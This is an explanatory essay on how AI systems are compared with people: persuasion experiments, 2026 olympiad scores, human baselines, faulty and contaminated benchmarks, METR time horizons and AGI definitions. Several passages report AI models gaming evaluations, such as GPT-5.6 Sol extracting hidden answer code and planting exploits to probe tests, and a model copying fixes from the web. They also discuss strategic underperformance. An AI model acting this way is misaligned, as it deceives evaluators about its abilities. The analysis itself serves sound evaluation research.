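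These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The experiments also involved only text chats between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that speaking face to face could change the result in either direction.

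### Perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced that their AI systems had scored 42 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored perfectly, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). A year earlier, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35, according to Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

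The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and the AI solutions were graded separately (Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ*, 2026). Xiaohongshu says it sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading, and that the rules set a deadline and prohibited human help. The press reports rely on the companies for these details. By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) published a statement in which the IMO's president confirmed its score that year.

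Deedy Das, an investor, said he gave the 2026 problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that they also scored 42. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian report, cites unnamed analysts who say AI agents based on Claude graded those answers. If so, only the two Chinese results were officially graded.

The IMO's marking is unusually careful. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, an account of an earlier olympiad, describes how coordinators decide the marks by using confidential marking schemes, hearing from team leaders and consulting one another to keep the marks consistent. At that olympiad's closing party, company representatives walked around with laptops and asked coordinators to mark AI solutions on the spot. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about that year's contest, calls claims of official grading based on a few such consultations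 "misrepresentations at best".

The system that earned the score also differs from the model that Xiaohongshu released to the public. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) reports that the company used a branch of its model inside a purpose-built harness, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to check and improve them. Asharq Al-Awsat adds that neither company had disclosed enough about its computing power or number of attempts for outsiders to compare them. Xiaohongshu says that nobody was allowed to choose among the system's answers, but a harness of this kind can presumably discard many failed proofs without human help.

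If the companies' accounts are right, their systems tied with the top seven students. The contestants are an unusual group, because they are all under 20 and countries send their strongest students. According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), the median contestant scored 16, and so did a small AI model, Qwen 3.6 35B A3B, at a cost of about 23 cents. That model is at human level if "human" means the median contestant, though most adults would struggle to earn any points. Professional mathematicians don't take part, so the scores give little basis for comparing any of these systems with them.

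### How human baselines go wrong

To produce a human baseline, researchers have to decide whom to recruit, what to tell them, how much to pay them, how long to give them, and how to combine their results. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They want to capture the full range of human ability, but also knowledge that people mostly gain through schooling. These aims conflict because the education requirement excludes many of the world's adults.

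Samples are often small. The first baseline for ARC-AGI-1's private tasks came from two people. The ARC-AGI-2 study had 407 participants, but no more than ten attempted each task in the final set. If six out of ten people solve a puzzle, the success rate in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Averaging over hundreds of puzzles gives a much more precise figure, so this uncertainty is mainly a problem for claims about individual puzzles.

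Researchers also tend to test whoever is easiest to reach. Chollet and colleagues tested people willing to spend 90 minutes solving puzzles in a conference room, and the *H-ARC* participants came from an online recruitment service. It is reassuring that Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between performance and occupation, mathematical background or the other traits they asked about, but they could only compare volunteers with each other.

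Incentives can distort a baseline even when the pay is good. The ARC-AGI-2 participants earned $5 per solved task, so someone stuck on a hard puzzle could make more money by moving on. Because Chollet and colleagues counted any view of more than five seconds as an attempt, a quick look followed by a skip could count as a failure. The 62% may understate what the participants could have done if they had worked on every puzzle until they solved it or ran out of ideas.

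In the persuasion experiments, the tournament's top performers had an effect 2.5 points larger than random members of the public did. They also had twice the hourly pay, bigger prizes and several hours of practice, so it isn't clear how much of the difference was due to talent.

Leaving out experts usually makes AI look better. If Hackenburg and colleagues had compared AI only with random members of the public, they would have reported a lead of 8.2 points. The lead over debaters was only slightly more than half that. But a job title doesn't reliably identify experts. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations and earned far more per hour than anyone else, yet they did no better than amateurs who had won their places in a tournament.

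Even published figures for the same human baseline can differ. Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes for a person to complete an ARC-AGI-2 task, while the later paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives about 5 minutes, nearly twice as long. The papers may measure time differently, but anyone comparing a model's speed with a person's has to choose one of the figures.

### Whether "human level" can be a definite property

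*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that these problems aren't only due to poor measurement. It holds that "human level" is a sociological comparison and can't define AGI, for two reasons. First, "human" isn't a definite standard, because people vary and there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine scores and no fixed budget of time and tools. Second, people aren't general in any formal sense. They fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and do well at tasks that resemble those of their own environment and culture.

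One can reply that "human level" is a definite property once the sample of people and the set of tasks are stated. Suppose someone claims that a system does better than 90% of a random sample of 1,000 British accountants on 200 particular tax returns, with two hours per return and the same software. That claim is either true or false, and anyone with the money can check it.

Majumdar's own framework allows such a claim. He evaluates a system relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that gives the probability of drawing each task, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. A system's generality score is its expected performance on a task drawn from that distribution. If we calculate the same score for each accountant, we can count how many the system outscores. His first reason is therefore a good objection to the bare phrase "human level", but not to a claim that fills in the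 missing details. Similarly, he holds that claims about AGI are undefined, rather than false, until someone states the tasks and resources. His second reason matters to people who want "human level" to mean "general", but not to someone choosing between software and an accountant.

The problem with this reply is that the answer depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a system scores 100% on arithmetic and 40% on judging what other people intend, while the average person scores 50% and 80%. If arithmetic makes up half of the test, the system wins by 70% to 65%, but reducing that share to 40% makes the person win by 68% to 64%, even though neither one's abilities have changed.

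Majumdar claims a stronger result, that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. This can happen when the change adds tasks on which the system's performance drops sharply. In practice, a system may have no such weakness near the tasks people care about, but a test containing only the original tasks can't rule one out. The accountants' test could show that the system does those tax returns better than most accountants, but not that it would be any good at advising a client whose business is about to fail.

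## "Surpassing" people on one dimension: what a test score does and does not show

Suppose an AI system takes the accountants' test and scores higher than 90% of them. It might still be worse than they are at preparing those tax returns. Getting from "the model scored higher" to "the model is better at this" takes several further claims:

1. The tasks are sound, so right answers earn points and wrong answers don't.
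2. The tasks are new to the model, which didn't see the answers in training.
3. The tasks are representative of the work in question.
4. The model did the tasks as intended, without copying the answers or tampering with the scoring.
5. The model succeeds reliably enough for the purpose.
6. The test has room at the top, meaning that some tasks are still too hard for the best performers.

### Faulty questions

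SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of programming ability until early 2026. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report or request in a public software project. The model is given the report and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to write a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which had helped to create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems.

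Most of these faults make scores too low. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a good fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers one of three bugs, but the tests check for all three. Tests that required a particular implementation affected 35.5% of the audited problems, and tests for features the description didn't mention affected another 18.8%.

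By that count, about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, were extremely difficult or impossible to pass without having seen the original fix. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading model had much less room to improve than the 19 points it was missing. The true share of faulty problems may be higher, because OpenAI only looked at problems that o3 tended to fail. If a problem's tests accepted bad fixes, o3 would usually have passed it, and OpenAI would not have reviewed it.

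OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. Some of the faults raise scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

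The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which is suspiciously high if 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least ten points of that score must have come from broken tasks. A model might pass those because of lenient tests, a lucky guess or a memory of the original fix. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail, but these audits also cast doubt on its models' successes.

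Mathematics has clearer right answers, but the people who write the answer key can still make mistakes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, maintains the FrontierMath problems with funding from OpenAI. It had estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final share as 42%.

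| Benchmark | What reviewers examined | Faulty problems | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because o3 often failed them | About 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | All 731 public tasks, with a close review of 286 | 200 to 249 | 27% to 34% |
| FrontierMath, all tiers | All 350 problems | 147 (135 corrected, 12 removed) | 42% |

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting FrontierMath raised all models' scores and left their ranking broadly the same. We would expect this if many answer keys were wrong, because a model that solves such a problem correctly loses the point and can earn it only by giving the same wrong answer. Tier 4, the hardest part, had 50 problems, of which Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven. If all 19 had wrong answer keys, a system that solved every problem correctly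 would originally have scored 62%. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's 98% on Tier 4 after the correction.

A faulty test can therefore rank models correctly while greatly understating what all of them can do. This matters more when comparing a model with people than when choosing between two models, unless the people took the same faulty test.

### Answers from memory and from the web

Models train on large amounts of public text, which can include a test and its answers. OpenAI first noticed this on SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, had introduced that setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus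 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for knowledge of the benchmark. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's ID number.

Memory helps a model most on the faulty problems. When a test accepts only one function name, a model that remembers the name passes, while a skilled programmer who has never seen the project's history fails. Comparing their scores would make the model look like the better programmer, even though its advantage came mostly from memory.

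A model can also look up the answer during the test. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, reviewed attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that in 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's edit history or the public web, according to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*).

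The score fell less than the 63% suggests. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them, so it could apparently have solved most of those problems by itself. Even the 14 points may overstate how much it depended on copying, because restricting the internet can also block ordinary documentation, which human programmers read all the time.

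### How METR measures a time horizon

A score of 60% means little unless we know how hard the tasks were. METR measures difficulty by how long the tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. This figure doesn't measure how long a model can work alone, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

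METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is based on over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one slow person. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses other evidence, such as an expert's estimate.

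METR then connects the model to a harness, adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each test task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. This produces a human time and a model success rate for every task.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to these results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. It is easiest to write in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

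odds of success = (H ÷ t)^k

Here *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length *H*, the odds of success are 1 to 1, or 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

For example, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at about four hours. If we take the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours, a task a quarter as long has four times the odds of success, so *k* is 1 and the odds are 16 hours divided by the length of the task.

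| Length of task for a skilled person | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| About 50 minutes | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| About 10 minutes | 99 to 1 | 99% |

Only the 16-hour and four-hour rows come from published figures. The others are calculated from the curve, so they are accurate only if the curve is. The 16-hour figure is also a lower bound. If the 50% horizon is actually longer and the 80% horizon is still four hours, the curve is flatter and the 95% horizon is shorter than 50 minutes. If the 80% horizon were three hours instead of four, the 95% horizon would be under half an hour.

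The curve doesn't hold everywhere. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely changes between about two and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch also makes the table's last row unreliable. If 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for models than two-minute ones, a tiny change in reliability could move the 99% horizon from two minutes to 30, or back.

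### How much reliability is enough

The most common complaint about METR's chart is that 50% success is a low bar. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that unreliability is the key problem with generative AI, and that nobody has data on METR's tasks at 95% or 99% success. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that broken tasks would heavily affect the result. (If 2% of the tasks are impossible, no model can reach 99% on the whole set.) METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects higher reliability levels to follow the same trend.

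Marcus is right about what models can do today, since a model with a 16-hour horizon at a 50% success rate can have a horizon of less than an hour at 95%. But his objection doesn't show that progress has been slower than METR reports. If the two horizons grow at the same rate, the 95% horizon also doubles every few months, from a lower starting point.

A model that succeeds half the time is good enough for some purposes. A programmer with good automatic tests can easily discard a failed attempt, but a client would soon replace an accountant who filed wrong returns half the time. Retrying helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because a model may fail some tasks every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model succeeds half the time on that mixed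 third, three attempts at every task would solve about 63% of them, compared with 88% if each attempt had an independent 50% chance.

A time horizon also doesn't show how the model's success rate compares with a person's, because METR uses only the successful human attempts to set the length of a task. A model that completes half of the 16-hour tasks would be ahead of skilled people if only 40% of them could finish such a task, and well behind if 90% could. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't by itself show that AI has matched people on tasks of up to 16 hours.

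Leaving out people's failed attempts also affects the horizon. Suppose three people finish a task in four hours and two give up after ten. METR would record four hours, although a typical person might need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

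ErnestScribbler found the doubling time much more robust, as every variation of the analysis changed it by less than 10%. METR also relied on a rate of growth in its report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But a claim that AI surpasses people is about a level, and METR's levels are less certain than its growth rates.

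### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its interim submissions to find out about the hidden tests.

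| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do those tasks, although Cursor's results suggest that a model may copy an answer it could have worked out. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about such a capable model. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far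 ahead of other models.

The suite had few long tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a test needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, because the failures put an upper limit on the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of about five to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for the long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. METR now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

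Changing the tasks can also change the estimates. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, so the changes mainly show how wide those intervals were.

Marcus points out that the suite can still measure much more progress if the threshold is 80% success instead of 50%. An 80% horizon of four hours is well within the range of METR's tasks, so METR can still use the 80% horizon to compare models that the 50% horizon no longer separates. But comparing a model with people on work that takes weeks would require longer tasks, and someone would have to pay skilled people to do them.

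In November 2026, METR added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design tasks, though, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

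### From test tasks to real work

The open-ended tasks respond to an old criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's original tasks are so contrived that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every METR task, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require the worker to economise on a limited resource. He also objects that METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its own circles.

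METR accepts much of this. It states that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of a professional's normal work, and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It also expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work. The original tasks all involved software engineering or research, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but at different levels.

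Training may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found faster progress on measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Benchmarks favour the same kinds of task for the same reason, so automatically scored tasks tend to overrepresent what models have practised most.

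AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which let us check how far benchmark results carry over to real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The success rate also varied with the type of work. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code to run finished models.

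Naam calculates from such data that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on real tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for vague requests and faulty tools. He estimates that extrapolating METR's results to current models gives horizons 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while the companies estimate the time for people who know the project. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster than a newcomer. Dividing by ten still leaves a gap of three or four times. His comparison also uses extrapolated horizons for models that METR hasn't measured, so the exact ratios are only rough. But the direction of the gap fits METR's own finding about messier tasks, so a score on clean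 tasks can't establish that a model is better than people at a whole job, even within software.

### When a low score is misleading

A low score can mislead as well. Solving a new and sound problem by itself shows that a model has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because the cause may be a confusing prompt, a broken tool or too little time. GPT-6 Astra got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the two harnesses. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI ends an attempt after a million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so a model that needed a little more would get no credit.

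Testers can reduce this error by looking for failures that have nothing to do with the model. METR tries its harness on practice tasks, fixes the problems it finds, and checks after the real test whether the model had enough tokens. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organisation, fixed several problems in its testing software, then checked its set-up by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This check would expose a serious handicap in the set-up, but a matching score doesn't prove that it brings out everything the model can do.

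A model might also do badly on purpose, for example if it could tell that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Such a check relies on the written reasoning being a fair record of how the model reached its answers.

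Repeated failure is stronger evidence when the people using the model are skilled and have good reasons to make it work. OpenAI's researchers know their own models well, and in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so poor prompting is unlikely to explain most of the failures on tasks of two to four hours. But the success rate on those tasks doubled between March and October, so the March figure was not a limit on what AI could do.

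## What "general" means: breadth of ability, or speed at learning new tasks

AGI has to be general, but even a sound test measures only one kind of ability. Some researchers call a system general if it can do most of the kinds of thinking that people do. Others call it general if it can learn new skills as efficiently as people do, whatever it can already do. A bright ten-year-old, for example, knows little law or calculus but can often work out a new game in minutes.

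### Ten abilities and one score

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed a detailed measure of breadth in *A Definition of AGI*. They based it on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities using more than a century of test results. Psychologists built the theory by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. People who score high on one vocabulary test, for example, usually score high on another, so both tests probably draw on the same ability.

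Hendrycks and his co-authors took ten broad abilities from the theory and made each worth up to 10% of a total score. They define AGI as a score of 100%.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
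| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarising the ending of a draft novel the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Finding a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
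| Hearing | Transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained most on reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and nothing on storing new memories. On the speed tests, both models earned full marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic but scored zero on seven others, many of which involve images, sounds or a mouse pointer.

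The framework lists tasks rather than fixed questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. This protects it from some of the problems that undermined SWE-bench Verified, but it also means that two careful graders can give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and his co-authors explain that a total of 100% represents mastery of everything they test, not a percentile, and is more than a typical graduate could manage. Burnell and colleagues complain that efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance.

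These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A current model would probably do better, particularly on the sorting-rule task, which is similar to what ARC-AGI-3 tests and on which GPT-5 scored zero. But a model that scored zero on long-term memory storage and got full marks on everything else would still score only 90%.

### How to combine the scores

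A total of 90% can hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn in *A Definition of AGI* that a system with that total but no memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

A different kind of average would expose the gap. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product. If a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, its ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 90, but its geometric mean is 0, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Both belong to a family of averages, which for scores x₁ to x₁₀ we can write as

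M(p) = ((x₁^p + … + x₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, M(*p*) is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages M(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By that method, GPT-5's score falls from 57% to less than 25%.

The table shows how the three methods treat a system with nine scores of 100.

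| Score on the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 90 | 63 | 56 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 77 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 93 |

With an arithmetic mean, extra mathematics makes up for missing memory. This suits someone who wants a system for many separate jobs, since a system that can't do one job in ten can still do the other nine. The geometric mean suits work that needs several abilities at once. Most work does, and Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that complex tasks rarely use one ability in isolation. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, which is a good argument against adding up the scores as they do.

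The geometric mean is also flawed because it is too sensitive to scores near zero. Raising the weakest score from 0 to 1 can move the total from 0 to 63, so one lucky answer on a memory test could greatly raise the total. Fourati's method makes this jump smaller but doesn't remove it.

The result also depends on how researchers divide abilities. The framework counts memory three times, as working memory, storage and retrieval. Merging these into one ability would raise GPT-5's arithmetic mean from 57% to about 65% and its geometric mean from 0% to about 58%.

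If "general" means having no major gaps, requiring a minimum score on every ability seems to me a better test than any average. Requiring full marks would be too strict, because plenty of capable adults can't keep a beat or picture how a flat shape folds into a cube. It makes more sense to base the minimum on what people actually achieve.

### DeepMind's comparison with people

Burnell and colleagues take roughly this approach in Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, which lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to use several building blocks together.

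They propose testing a system in three stages. Evaluators first give it a broad set of tasks aimed at each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, because a quirk of one format can help or hurt a system. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty.

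This produces a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty is likely to struggle in some real situations, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further checks before drawing conclusions, since no sample captures everything people can do.

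If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but most people would still not be above the median on every one. A system that was would therefore be more evenly capable than most people in the sample.

The framework's main weakness is that it doesn't yet show how well current systems perform. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also concede that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

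### Whether human categories fit machines

Both frameworks take their categories from the study of people, and there are good reasons to doubt that mach“abilities” group in the same way. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups tests together because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. A machine can do very well on one test and fail another in the same group. A person who can follow a long story can usually recount it the next day, whereas a model may analyse a whole novel and retain nothing after the conversation ends.

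Burnell and colleagues expect some aspects of human thinking to be irrelevant to machines and some machine abilities to have no human counterpart. Language models, for example, take in text directly, while people have to see it, hear it or feel it as braille. Burnell and colleagues also avoid the distinction between short-term and long-term memory, because it describes mechanisms in the human brain. They assess only how well a system keeps track of information over time. *A Definition of AGI* keeps the distinction, which has a large effect on its total score.

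Even so, human categories make a reasonable checklist for finding gaps in a machine's abilities, however it works inside, because AGI is by definition a comparison with people. The categories are less useful for predicting how a machine will do on other tasks. A person who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good working memory for other things too, but a model with the same score may not.

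### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. A test of breadth would give the same score to a system that mastered a card game in 20 hands and one that needed 20 million.

This account still requires breadth. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI in its benchmark paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That covers a very broad range of skills, and a benchmark can only test a sample of them.

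ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its own competition. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". They allowed only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals.

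Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player what the guards are or that there is a way out.

### The scoring rule

Finishing a level isn't enough for a good score, because the number of actions also matters. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI used, then

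level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h ÷ a)²

*VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness for the games, takes this version from the official scoring software. The formula in ARC Prize's own paper applies the square after the cap, which would allow 132% and contradicts the 115% maximum in that paper's text. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without penalty.

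| Actions the AI used, if the human baseline is 20 | Level score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 115% |

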